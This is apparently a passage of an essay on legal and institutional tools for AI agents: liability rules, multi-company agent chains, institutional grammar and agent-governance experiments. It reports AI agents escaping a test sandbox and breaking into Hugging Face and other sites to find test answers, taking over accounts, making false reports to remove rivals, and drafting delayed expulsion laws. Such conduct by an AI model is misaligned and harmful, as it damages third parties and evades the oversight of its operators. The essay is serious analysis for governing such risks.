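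An agent's boundary stays intact when it reads an offer in its inbox and accepts it, but secretly editing its memory to make it accept breaches that boundary. Property rights extend this protection beyond a person's body or an agent's memory to houses, accounts and servers.

Critch also suggests that boundaries help settle what happens when people fail to agree. The rule "each keeps what is inside its own boundary" determines that outcome, which a list of what each side wants does not, and strangers might arrive at the rule independently. It would give A and B the starting point they lack while nobody knows who has the right.

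Boundaries work better against intrusion than against crowding. When A sends a million queries to a public database, it uses the channel built for queries and crosses no boundary, but other users still have to wait. The Amazon case is hard for a related reason. Comet's assistant logs in with the customer's own password, and the equation doesn't determine whether her account lies inside her boundary or Amazon's.

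## Liability: what is owed to people who never agreed

Contracts and sales of property both need the other party's consent, but nobody asked the 1,000 ordinary users whether A could slow down their database. Liability is a duty to compensate for harm, whether or not the harmed person had agreed to anything. A delivery company whose van hits a cyclist owes her compensation even if they have never dealt with each other. The parties to a contract choose the payment in advance, whereas a court usually sets the payment for liability after the harm.

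Liability can remove an externality too. If A's principal expects to pay for all the harm A does, it has a reason to count that harm when deciding how A should behave.

### Consent first or payment afterwards

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes two ways to protect a right. Under a property rule, anyone who wants to take or damage something must first agree on a price with the holder. Under a liability rule, they may go ahead without consent but must pay what a court thinks the loss is worth. The law often protects the same thing in both ways. For example, someone who wants to live in a house must pay what the owner asks, while someone who accidentally drives into it owes the cost of the damage.

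Either side can hold the right, so there are four possible rules for the shared database.

| | Property rule | Liability rule |
|---|---|---|
| The users hold the right | A needs every user's permission | A may slow the service but must pay for the harm |
| A holds the right | The users must pay A whatever it asks to hold back | The users can make A hold back but must pay for what A loses |

Suppose A must pay for all the harm it does to the users and B's principal. Heavy use earns A's principal 10 but costs 16 in damages, rerouted use earns 9 and costs 13, and light use earns 6 and costs 2. A chooses light use, which is the best outcome overall, and nobody has to find and persuade a thousand users. Under a property rule, A would need 1,001 permissions even for light use, and any one person could hold out for most of the gain.

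This result depends on everyone claiming what they are owed. If the users don't bother, because each loses only about a cent a day, A's principal pays only B's principal. A then reroutes, as it did under the contract between the two principals, and the users are worst off.

A liability rule also replaces the owner's price with a court's estimate, which may be too low. If people could take whatever they liked and pay an estimate later, few would ask first. Calabresi and Melamed argued that theft carries criminal penalties because a thief who had to pay only the market price could turn every property rule into a liability rule.

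Requiring consent beforehand suits deliberate acts that affect a few easily identified people, such as copying a company's private files. Compensation afterwards is better suited to accidents and acts that affect many strangers, since nobody can bargain in advance with everyone they might harm. A break-in by an AI agent fits neither case well. The law against hacking works as a property rule, which requires consent first, but a company whose agent breaks in without instructions never decided whether to seek consent.

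### How much care each rule produces

Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it even if they were careful, whereas under negligence they pay only if they were careless. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, says a negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal connection between the failure and the injury.

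Suppose a company tests an agent that might escape and do $1 million of damage to strangers. The table gives the cost per test of three levels of care, in thousands of dollars.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of escape | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| Isolated network | 20 | 4% | 40 | 60 |
| Isolated network and constant monitoring | 50 | 2% | 20 | 70 |

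Isolation is the best choice because it costs 20 and prevents 60 of expected harm, while adding monitoring would cost another 30 and prevent only 20 more. The American judge Learned Hand used this comparison to describe negligence in 1947. Under his test, people are careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm they could expect it to prevent.

With no liability, the company pays only for its own precautions, so it takes none. Under strict liability, it pays the total in the last column, so it chooses isolation because that total is lowest. Under negligence, a court that compares the same totals will treat isolation as reasonable care. The company then expects to pay 100 with no precautions, 20 with isolation, and 50 with both isolation and monitoring, so it again chooses isolation.

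The two rules differ in who bears the remaining 40. If each test is worth 50 to the company, then under negligence it gains 30 from every test and runs as many as it can, although each test does strangers 40 of harm and so leaves the company and strangers together 10 worse off. Under strict liability, a test costs the company 60, so it stops testing. Negligence makes people act carefully but doesn't limit how often they act, as the economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980, and this matters for software that can repeat an action a million times.

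Negligence also requires a court to know what precautions the company took and which ones were reasonable. If outsiders can't tell whether the company monitored the agent, the company can save money by not monitoring it. Strict liability avoids this problem because the victim needs to prove only that the agent caused the harm. But it gives potential victims less reason to protect themselves, since a website owner who left passwords in public view would still get full compensation. Courts can deal with this by reducing compensation for careless victims.

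Both rules depend on the company's ability to pay damages. Suppose it has only $300,000 available. Under strict liability, taking no precautions costs it 10 per cent of $300,000, or $30,000, while isolation costs $20,000 plus 4 per cent of $300,000, or $32,000 in total. The company therefore takes no precautions. Negligence works better, because isolation costs $20,000 and frees the company from damages. If the company has less than $200,000, negligence fails too, because taking no precautions then costs it less than isolation.

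Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay "judgment-proof". Even a big company can be judgment-proof if the harm is large enough, and a rich one can put its riskiest agents in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. One response is compulsory insurance, which a later section covers.

### A task that passes through three companies

In the example so far, one company runs one agent. Srinivasan argues in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that the law is designed for this case, but that agents increasingly delegate work to agents from other companies. She considers a chain in which agent A, built by company X, hands a task to agent B, built by company Y, which calls agent C, built by company Z.

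Suppose a restaurant owner asks A (here, A and B are not the agents that share a database) to find the best price for new tables by evening. A passes the task and the deadline to B. B decides to check all 300 tables that a small furniture maker lists, and calls C to fetch the prices. C sends its requests quickly and resends any that fail. This slows the furniture maker's website, so more requests fail and C resends those too. The site goes down for a day, and the furniture maker loses $9,000 in orders. Each agent acted sensibly on its own, but their combined actions caused the harm.

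Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects in their products. None of the three agents is obviously defective. The company that assembles a product is usually liable for how the parts work together, so the furniture maker might sue X. But X never chose B or C, since A picked B in the middle of the task and B picked C. As Srinivasan points out, the usual rules about component parts assume that someone chose the parts in advance. American product liability also generally excludes financial losses, such as lost orders, when there is no injury or property damage.

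Under the rule of *respondeat superior*, employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. An AI agent isn't an employee, but the restaurant owner can't escape responsibility on that ground. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that a leading summary of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. This reasoning works for A but is less convincing for B and C, which the restaurant owner didn't choose and may never have heard of. If B and C resemble workers at all, they are closer to independent contractors, for whom employers usually aren't liable.

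Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the whole sum from any one of several wrongdoers, who then divide the cost among themselves. The furniture maker would like this rule because she wouldn't have to work out each company's share, and she could still collect everything from X if Y and Z went bankrupt. But she must first show that each company she sues contributed to the harm. Srinivasan notes that most systems keep no adequate record of what one agent passed to another, so neither the victim nor the court can reconstruct what happened.

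Responsibility was easier to trace in a real case involving two companies. According to OpenAI, an outside company, Irregular, was testing OpenAI's models on invented targets. One target happened to share its name with a real website, a configuration error had left the test connected to the internet, and the model broke into the real site. The site's owner would know which company built the model and which ran the test, and could identify a specific human mistake.

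### Why splitting the bill weakens everyone's care

Now suppose the furniture maker wins against all three companies and the court divides the damages equally among them. Before the accident, each company could have spent $2,000 on a precaution that reduced the expected harm by $3,000. But the precaution would have saved the company only a third of that, $1,000, in expected damages, so none of them would have taken it. Together, the three precautions would have cost $6,000 and reduced the expected harm by $9,000.

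The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general result of this kind in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). If a team divides exactly what it produces and nobody can observe who contributed what, no way of dividing the product gives every member a reason to put in the effort that would be best for the team.

The same reasoning applies to dividing a loss. Let $D$ be the expected harm, which falls as the companies spend more on care, and let $c_i$ be company $i$'s spending. If company $i$ pays a share $s_i$ of the harm, it chooses $c_i$ to make $c_i+s_iD$ as small as possible, so it stops spending when

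$$-s_i\frac{\partial D}{\partial c_i}=1,\qquad\text{whereas the best stopping point for everyone together is}\qquad -\frac{\partial D}{\partial c_i}=1.$$

The two conditions agree only if $s_i=1$, which means every company pays for the entire harm. With three companies, the payments add up to three times the victim's loss.

Holmström dropped the requirement that the sums balance. A court could charge each company the full harm, compensate the victim once and give the rest to the state. Each company would then save $3,000 by spending $2,000. If the victim received all the money, she would profit from the accident, so she might provoke one or exaggerate the harm. Large total damages also give the companies a reason to work together to hide the harm.

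A negligence rule can avoid the problem if the court can see how careful each company was. If only one company skipped its precaution, it would be liable for the whole harm, so it would have a strong reason to take the precaution. Liability therefore depends heavily on records of what agents do, and a later section describes how those records work.

Srinivasan also wants legislators to specify how to divide liability when agents from different developers combine without a person's approval. They could, she suggests, presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise. The furniture maker would then know to sue X. Y and Z might become careless, but X could make its agent work only with companies that had agreed to repay it for harm they cause. Such contracts are much easier to arrange than contracts with every website an agent might visit.

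### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious real case so far involved no chain of companies, yet the law still offered no easy remedy. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models it was testing for hacking ability, with some safeguards deliberately switched off, had escaped from an isolated test environment. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to find answers to the test.

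According to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), which summarises the technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents ran code on Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. The effect on Hugging Face's customers seems to have been small. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with the test. OpenAI also found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services.

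Dickinson Wright lists other victims, among them RubyGems, a distributor of software packages that had to pause new sign-ups after an attack in May. Independent researchers attributed that attack to OpenAI's agents. The list also includes an Australian government website that held health information, and attempts on the US Department of Commerce. By autumn, OpenAI had notified "dozens of third parties". *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during security tests.

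People can't claim compensation until they know who harmed them. The Record reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and went to law enforcement without knowing whose agent was responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and went public on 21 July.

Other victims waited longer than five days to learn who had attacked them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had published them. It also describes evidence that the agents took over two Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals should have prompted it to respond sooner. That concession would help anyone who sued it for negligence.

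Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. According to Jacobs, in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, he instead asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents did and for $100 million worth of computing power for researchers to build defences. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request at the time, but it worked with Hugging Face on the investigation and admitted it to a programme that gives defenders access to OpenAI's models.

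If Hugging Face sued, the obvious law would be the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Amazon invoked against Perplexity. Under it, a victim with losses of at least $5,000 can claim compensation, but only if the access was intentional. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports law firms' view that no court has yet decided how to determine intent when a program causes the intrusion.

Schneier asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI, and compares the incident to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. Its author, Robert Morris, was convicted. An appeals court held in 1991 that prosecutors had to prove he meant to access the computers but not that he meant to damage them. Morris released his program on purpose, whereas there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted its models to enter Hugging Face's systems, which weakens the comparison.

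Parties other than the hacked companies have filed two lawsuits. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws. It argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST may first have to show that it can sue, because private parties can normally use the unfair-competition law only if they have lost money or property.

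Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*, the state wants a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without guardrails that a third party has approved.

In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, both suits rely on a property rule, since the plaintiffs ask courts to forbid conduct rather than set a price for it. That makes sense if future harm could exceed what OpenAI can pay, but such orders would not compensate Hugging Face or anyone else for past harm.

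### Laws, bills and small print

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't create a new claim, so the furniture maker would still have to prove carelessness or a defect. A defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. Srinivasan adds that when agents from three companies interact, AB 316 doesn't settle which company should pay.

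On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that would deal with the problem of intent. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would extend the federal hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. This would bring the law closer to negligence, since victims could base their claims on what a company should have done instead of what it intended.

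The bill has not become law, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation. In the discussion Keith reports, some experts also warned against assigning criminal intent to a developer merely because its agent did something unlawful.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply it to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If a case is so complex that a defect would be excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the victim shows that it is likely. If several companies are liable, a victim can claim the full sum from any of them, and a company can't use a contract to escape its liability to victims. But only individuals can claim, mainly for injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data files, so the directive doesn't cover the furniture maker's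 lost orders or Hugging Face's costs.

AI providers use contracts to shift responsibility to their customers. According to The National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*, Meta's terms for businesses, in effect since 30 October, make the customer entirely responsible for AI errors, and a business accepts them by continuing to use Meta's products. Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for all actions Claude takes for them. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that businesses using one OpenAI service give up certain claims connected with its business agents.

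These terms can't take away an outsider's right to sue, because the outsider never accepted them. They affect whether the provider or the customer bears the cost. In Coase's world without transaction costs, the two would assign the cost to whichever could prevent the harm more cheaply. When nobody negotiates the terms, the cost may fall on a restaurant owner who can't change how the model works and can't afford to pay. A separate bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, includes a part on "unconscionable liability limitations" and would give people a federal right to sue.

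### Companies run by AI, and registers of agents

All these rules need a defendant. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) divides the problem of finding one into two parts. "Thin" identification connects an AI system's action to a responsible human. "Thick" identification distinguishes individual AI agents as lasting actors with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the one that misbehaved. The paper argues that the law needs both, because people often won't know what their agents are doing.

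The attack on Hugging Face shows why thick identification is hard. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents carried out the attack and more than 1,200 had used a shared message board (cited by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). A penalty aimed at "the agent" could apply to one of these agents, all of them, or the model they ran on.

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and defend itself in court. Each of its official acts would carry a digital certificate, which a victim could use to trace the act to the A-corp and its human owners. The owners could be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

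They expect A-corps to solve the thick problem without anyone counting agents. An AI system needs money and computing power for almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. Its AI managers would therefore share control only with systems that had the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would lose their resources and disappear, and the survivors would behave like single agents that want to avoid paying damages. This argument depends on the previous section's idea that ownership gives an AI system something to lose.

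The certificate works well for contracts, because the other side can refuse to deal without one. But an agent that breaks into a server has no reason to show one, so investigators would have to trace it differently, perhaps through the computing power it used. A-corps could also be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay damages. If the law protected their owners as it protects ordinary shareholders, an owner could give a risky A-corp very little money and lose only that. Until competition drove badly run A-corps out of business, outsiders would bear the harm those companies did. Arbel and colleagues also discuss the objections that AI managers might turn against people once they were strong enough, and that A-corps could gradually take power away from humans.

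A public register would be a smaller change. A bill from Senator Mark Warner (2026) would have the Federal Trade Commission run one for agents that act for consumers, and would also create a duty of loyalty to the user. Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have a federal agency write standards for identifying and monitoring agents. Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's sponsors, compares this to licence plates, which let someone hit by a car find out who is responsible (IANS, *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*).

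A register of consumer agents would probably not have helped Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Licence plates also work partly because a car without one is easy to spot, whereas an unregistered agent can pass for a person. Websites could turn away every visitor that doesn't identify itself, but that would also exclude people who prefer to stay anonymous.

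## Institutions: rules, powers, enforcement and correction

A licence plate helps an injured cyclist only because drivers must display it, an office keeps the register, the police may look up the owner, and a court decides whether the owner pays. An institution is a system of public rules like these, which sets out who may do what, who decides, and what happens after a breach. Contracts, property rights and liability all depend on institutions. Unless someone has the job of checking A's queries, B's principal can't tell whether A kept its promise to reroute them. Even with checking, the promise gives B's principal little protection if nobody has the power to make A's principal pay.

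### The parts of a rule

*A Grammar of Institutions* (Crawford and Ostrom, 1995) divides a rule into five parts. This rule for the shared database is an example: "Agents with a key must not send more than 100 queries a minute between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., or else the operator will suspend their key for a day."

| Part | Crawford and Ostrom's term | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Attributes | Agents with a key |
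| May, must or must not | Deontic | must not |
| What | Aim | send more than 100 queries a minute |
| When or where | Conditions | between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. |
| Or else | Or else | the operator will suspend their key for a day |

Without the "or else", the statement is a norm. Without the "or else" or the "must not", it is only a shared strategy, such as "agents run their heavy queries at night". Ostrom's (2005) everyday example of a norm is a notice to clean up after using the office microwave, and her example of a shared strategy is the habit that the caller rings back if a phone call drops.

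Norms can still change behaviour. Ostrom represents this by adding a term to a person's payoff for the guilt or lost reputation that a breach brings. In the running example, A's principal gains 4 a day from heavy use compared with light use. If a breach costs it $\delta$ in guilt and reputation, and it also faces a penalty $S$ with probability $p$, then it prefers light use when

$$\delta + pS > 4.$$

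A norm deters a breach only through $\delta$, the weight of guilt and lost reputation, while a rule with an "or else" adds the expected penalty $pS$, the chance of being caught times the penalty. For a principal that feels no guilt and has no reputation to lose, $\delta$ is zero. If the operator catches one breach in ten, the penalty must then exceed 40 to outweigh a gain of 4.

The "or else" is usually itself a rule. Siddiki, Brady and Frantz (2023), in *The Institutional Grammar*, discuss a regulation under which the owners of wastewater plants must submit a maintenance plan within a year, or else a government department will suspend their licence. The second half has its own actor and action, so one can ask what happens if the department does nothing. The database operator might likewise overlook A's breaches because A's principal is a good customer. A further rule could let other users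 complain to a regulator, but the chain has to end with people who do their job without being threatened with a further penalty.

Some rules define things instead of telling anyone what to do. In Siddiki and colleagues' example, "effluent" means water that flows out of a treatment process. The database also needs a definition that counts all of one principal's keys as one key. Otherwise, A can get round the limit by opening a second account.

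Instructions to language models mostly don't specify a consequence for disobeying them. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that prompts therefore give agents only norms. It proposes a "governance graph", a set of rules stored as data that constrains agents while they run and attaches a consequence to each breach.

### Permission, duty, power and ability

A permission becomes a right only if another rule gives somebody else a duty to respect it or make it effective. Ostrom points out that American labour law permits people above a certain age to work, but nobody has a duty to employ them. Similarly, an agent with a key is permitted to query the database, but its principal has no claim when the server is down unless the operator owes its customers a working service.

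A power is a capacity, given by rules, to change what people may or must do. It is different from both a permission and a duty. The operator exercises a power when it suspends A's key, because A then loses its permission to query. A judge exercises a power by ordering A's principal to pay, which creates a duty. An agent might have permission to spend $50 of its principal's money but no power to commit the principal to a year's subscription.

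Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, also distinguish power from ability, which is what someone can actually do. In their example, an owner leaves goods with a broker to sell. If the broker goes bankrupt, it loses its authority to sell, and a creditor may seize the goods. The table shows three ways authority and ability can differ, with a parallel for AI agents in the last column.

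| Mismatch | The broker | An AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Power without ability | The broker has sold the goods but still has authority to sell them | A manager may shut an agent down but has no working switch |
| Duty without ability | The owner told the broker to sell, but the creditor has taken the goods | An agent must delete a file that it can no longer open |
| Ability without power | The bankrupt broker has no authority to sell, but the goods are still in the shop | A former contractor's agent still has a working password |

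The last mismatch is probably the most dangerous with AI agents. Marino and colleagues cite the break-in at Hugging Face to illustrate how agents can combine tools they are permitted to use to get further than the designers intended.

Their method for finding such mismatches keeps two descriptions of a process side by side. One tracks the physical situation, such as whether the goods are in the shop, and so determines which steps are possible. The other lists everyone's current powers and duties. Each step can change both. A designer can then go through every situation the process might reach and check, for each agent $a$ and action $t$, that

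$$\text{can}(a,t)\Rightarrow\text{power}(a,t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{power}(a,t)\ \text{or}\ \text{duty}(a,t)\Rightarrow\text{possible}(a,t),$$

where "possible" means that $a$ could do $t$ now or after some further steps. In words, agents can do only what they have authority to do, and nobody has a power or duty that has become impossible to carry out. In the broker's case, the check would prompt the designer to take the goods out of the shop at the same moment as the authority to sell them. It works only for actions that somebody thought to include in the description.

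### Preventing a breach or punishing it

Software can come close to limiting agents to what they have authority to do, which would make prohibitions impossible to break. A server with a limit of 100 queries a minute can refuse the 101st, whereas a speed limit on a road usually works by punishing drivers afterwards.

A server can enforce a query limit just by counting queries. It needn't find out which company runs the agent or whether that company could pay a fine, and it can stop agents that the threat of a fine wouldn't deter. Prevention also suits harm that nobody can undo, such as a leak of medical records. But somebody has to describe the forbidden act in advance, precisely enough for a program to recognise it, and the program will also refuse a hospital that urgently needs 150 queries in a minute. Under a penalty, the hospital could exceed the limit and explain itself later.

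*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), part of the POLIS research programme, compared written rules with automatic checks. In the main experiment, a language model plans work for an organisation, Alpha, and holds a confidential file that needs a specialist. It can use Alpha's own specialist or send the file to a better one at another organisation, Beta. Sending it to Beta is a violation unless the model first gets approval or, where the rules allow it, removes the sensitive content.

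The outside specialist is worth 10 points, or 9 if the model asks for approval. Staying inside Alpha is worth 10, 8, 5 or 2 points, and lower values make the violation more tempting. With six kinds of business, four levels of temptation, four types of situation and four models, each arrangement had 384 episodes.

| Arrangement | Violations | Finished without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 12.0% | 86.5% |
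| Short written rule | 7.0% | 90.9% |
| Detailed written rule | 0% | 95.1% |
| Detailed written rule, plus the file's original permission | 1.8% | 93.5% |
| Automatic check against the file's current label | 5.7% | 93.2% |
| Automatic check against the file's original permission | 0% | 95.6% |

With no rules, violations rose from zero at the lowest level of temptation to 20.8 per cent at the highest. The check against the current label let some violations through because an ordinary edit could change the label without changing what Alpha had permitted.

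No violations occurred under either the detailed written rule or the check against the original permission. Under the written rule, the models never tried to send the file improperly. Under the check, they tried in 51 episodes, and the software blocked them every time and let them choose again. In 44 of those episodes, they then finished the task properly. Ending the task at the blocked attempt would also have prevented the violations, but it would have left those 44 tasks unfinished.

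In Crawford and Ostrom's terms, the detailed rule was only a norm, since it specified no penalty. Under the rule, summarising, translating or relabelling a file didn't lift a restriction, and models had to ask for approval if they needed outside help. The lack of a penalty therefore matters less than *Institutional AI* implies, at least for models that are inclined to follow instructions. But the effect of a written rule depends on how a model interprets it. When Abdullah X reworded the tasks in a separate test, the detailed rule allowed violations in 1.7 per cent of episodes, while the check against the original permission still allowed none.

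Zero violations in 384 episodes is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 per cent, which would be serious for an agent that handles thousands of files a day. The tasks were small and artificial, and the specialists never acted, so the experiment had only one real decision-maker. No model was instructed to look for a way round the rules. The automatic check would probably hold up better against a model that was looking for one, because it doesn't rely on the model's cooperation.

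### Predictable and correctable

An institution is predictable if people can foresee, from its public rules, how the agents under it will behave. It is correctable if people can find a breach, trace it to whoever is responsible, remedy it, and amend the rule if the rule was at fault. An institution can have one quality without the other. A server that always enforces a published limit is predictable, but it isn't correctable if nobody can challenge a bad limit. A judge who decides every case by instinct might remedy many wrongs, but nobody could predict the rulings.

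Predictability requires published rules and some assurance that agents follow them. B's principal can plan its queries if it knows that A can't send more than 100 a minute. Where no server enforces the rule, an independent body could certify agents. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, suggest certificates that state, for example, which tools an agent can use or how it handles sensitive data. They also warn that certifiers can be careless or captured. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often didn't check them, and one analysis found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than those without.

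Publishing a rule can also change behaviour in unintended ways. In another POLIS experiment, four agents requested shares of 100 units of computing power, and the software cut any request above 30 down to 30. Agents that needed less than 30 almost never requested exactly 30 when they didn't know the limit, but some did once they knew it. Among agents told to maximise everyone's welfare, this happened in 2 cases before they knew the limit and in 16 of 256 afterwards. Also telling the agents to request only what the task needed reduced this to zero. The effect was small, but it suggests that a published maximum should come with an explanation of its purpose.

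### What correction needs

Correction, like liability, depends on knowing who committed the breach. Chan and colleagues discuss ways to link agents to people or companies that can be held responsible for them, and to give each running copy of an agent its own ID. If an agent splits a job among several helper agents, the helpers' IDs can identify the agent that created them.

A trusted intermediary could keep people's identities private and reveal them only when someone has a legal claim, much as an internet provider can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. Chan and colleagues note that even then, thieves could steal IDs or use them to find valuable targets, and less anonymity could deter whistleblowers.

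Each agent's identity has to be linked to a record of what it did. In the case of the furniture maker whose website crashed, a useful entry might read: "14:02, agent C, working for agent B on a task from agent A, sent 300 requests and resent 120 that failed." With such entries from all three companies, a court could see who chose to check every table and who kept resending. The record also has to be hard to alter. In an append-only record, a company can add a correction but can't erase the original entry.

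*Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) shows how much a small detail in a record can matter. In its simulated mining settlement, saboteurs cut the supports of mine walls at night, the walls collapse days later, and a tribunal decides the cause. The tribunal's rules didn't require a close inspection if a sign had already marked the wall as weak, so it often missed the saboteurs' tool marks and blamed an innocent party. The researchers changed one rule, so that each warning also recorded the reading it replaced. The tribunal could then tell a wall that had weakened overnight from one that had been weak for weeks, and it examined the first kind closely.

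Out of 107 verdicts on sabotaged walls, the number that blamed an innocent party fell from 44 to 4, and the number of correct verdicts rose from 35 to 75. The other 28 cases remained unexplained under both rules, so the improvement didn't come from the tribunal refusing to decide more often. The result comes from a single invented world whose inhabitants were simple programs.

In other tests, the researchers shut agents down mid-task and found that the record alone was enough to recover what each had committed to do. A replacement agent can take over an unfinished duty only if the duty is recorded outside the old agent's memory.

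Somebody also has to judge whether an accusation is true. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested what happens if nobody does. They simulated advertisers on social media, rival chatbots and a fishery, and let agents report one another for breaking the rules. Any report removed the accused agent at once. Half the agents ran on a model that the researchers had trained to give bad advice and write insecure code, tasks unrelated to the simulations.

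The badly trained advertisers and chatbots made false reports to get rid of competitors, although nobody had taught them to. Well-behaved agents disappeared almost as fast as the badly trained ones. In the fishery, the badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing also hurts the agent that reports it.

Better procedures scored each agent's past reliability and lowered that score more steeply for repeated false reports. The best procedure removed bad agents as successfully as the original rule but wrongly removed half as many good ones. Some innocent agents are still removed without a remedy, so the accused need a way to appeal to someone who had no part in the first decision.

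One remedy is to reverse the act. Chan and colleagues propose "rollbacks", which would let a service cancel an agent's mistaken order or restore an earlier setting. A rollback can't make people forget a leaked file, so much of the harm still requires compensation, the subject of liability law.

An organisation can do all of this by itself only for its own agents. Reid and colleagues explain that companies can agree to common rules on a shared trading platform, but that the open internet has no central authority. The operator of the free database can block A's key, but it can't make A's principal hand over its logs or accept a judge's decision, though a court might be able to if both are within its reach.

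### Agents that write and vote on their own laws

An institution also needs rules for changing its rules. Ostrom distinguished operational rules, which govern everyday conduct, from collective-choice rules, which determine who may change the operational rules and how. For example, the 100-query limit is an operational rule, while a requirement that two thirds of the users approve any new limit is a collective-choice rule.

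In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave language models this kind of authority in a version of the GovSim fishery. After each round of fishing, five agents talk, and each may propose a law written as a short computer program. A law can limit catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or expel a member. Software first runs each proposed law on a copy of the world and rejects it if, for instance, it would create money from nothing. The agents see a summary with a preview of the law's effects and then vote. A law that wins a majority runs automatically every round, so the agents can't ignore it.

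Each of the five agents needs 7 units of fish a round (35 in total) and drops out permanently if it runs short and has no savings. Rehm compared groups with and without the power to make laws, using eight models and 40 runs for each condition. A run counted as a success if the group lasted 12 rounds and no agent starved.

| Lake | Sustainable catch per round at the end | Success without laws | Success with laws |
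|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small for five | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the plentiful lake is large, but it could be due to chance. It is no longer statistically significant after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made.

In the smallest lake, 28 units can feed exactly four agents, so without extra savings someone has to leave or starve. The agents recognised this and often proposed expulsions, but voted them down. Limits on catches passed 35.4 per cent of the time, while laws whose preview named the agent to be expelled passed 1.6 per cent of the time. Success in this lake rose to 27.5 per cent when the group started with a shared reserve of 100 units, because the agents passed laws to distribute the reserve and hardly any laws to expel members. Giving the models more time to reason raised success by the same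 amount, but those groups survived by expelling members.

Rehm then tested how far the vote depended on what the ballot displayed. He kept an expulsion law the same except for when it would take effect. If the law acted at once, the preview named the victim and 8.3 per cent of votes were in favour. If it acted only in a later crisis, the preview showed no effect and 54.7 per cent were in favour. Two thirds of voters mentioned the removal in their reasons when voting on a delayed expulsion, so they weren't simply fooled. Replacing the summary with the full program made the agents more cautious about both versions, but the delayed one remained far more popular.

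This makes the group's decisions harder to predict. All the rules were public and the voters could describe them, yet changing the preview changed what the group was willing to enact. An agent could exploit this to get rid of a rival by writing a law that would catch the rival later. Procedural safeguards made voters less willing to expel another agent. When Rehm told them that an expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, support fell by 28 percentage points. Telling them that the expelled agent would not survive reduced support by only 10 points.

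Rehm fixed the agents' collective-choice rules, including the majority vote and the list of things a law could change. When one agent could enact laws alone, success in the smallest lake was 15 per cent, but that agent also passed fewer laws than the groups did, so the comparison doesn't settle whether voting itself was the obstacle.

### New institutions for agents that can be copied

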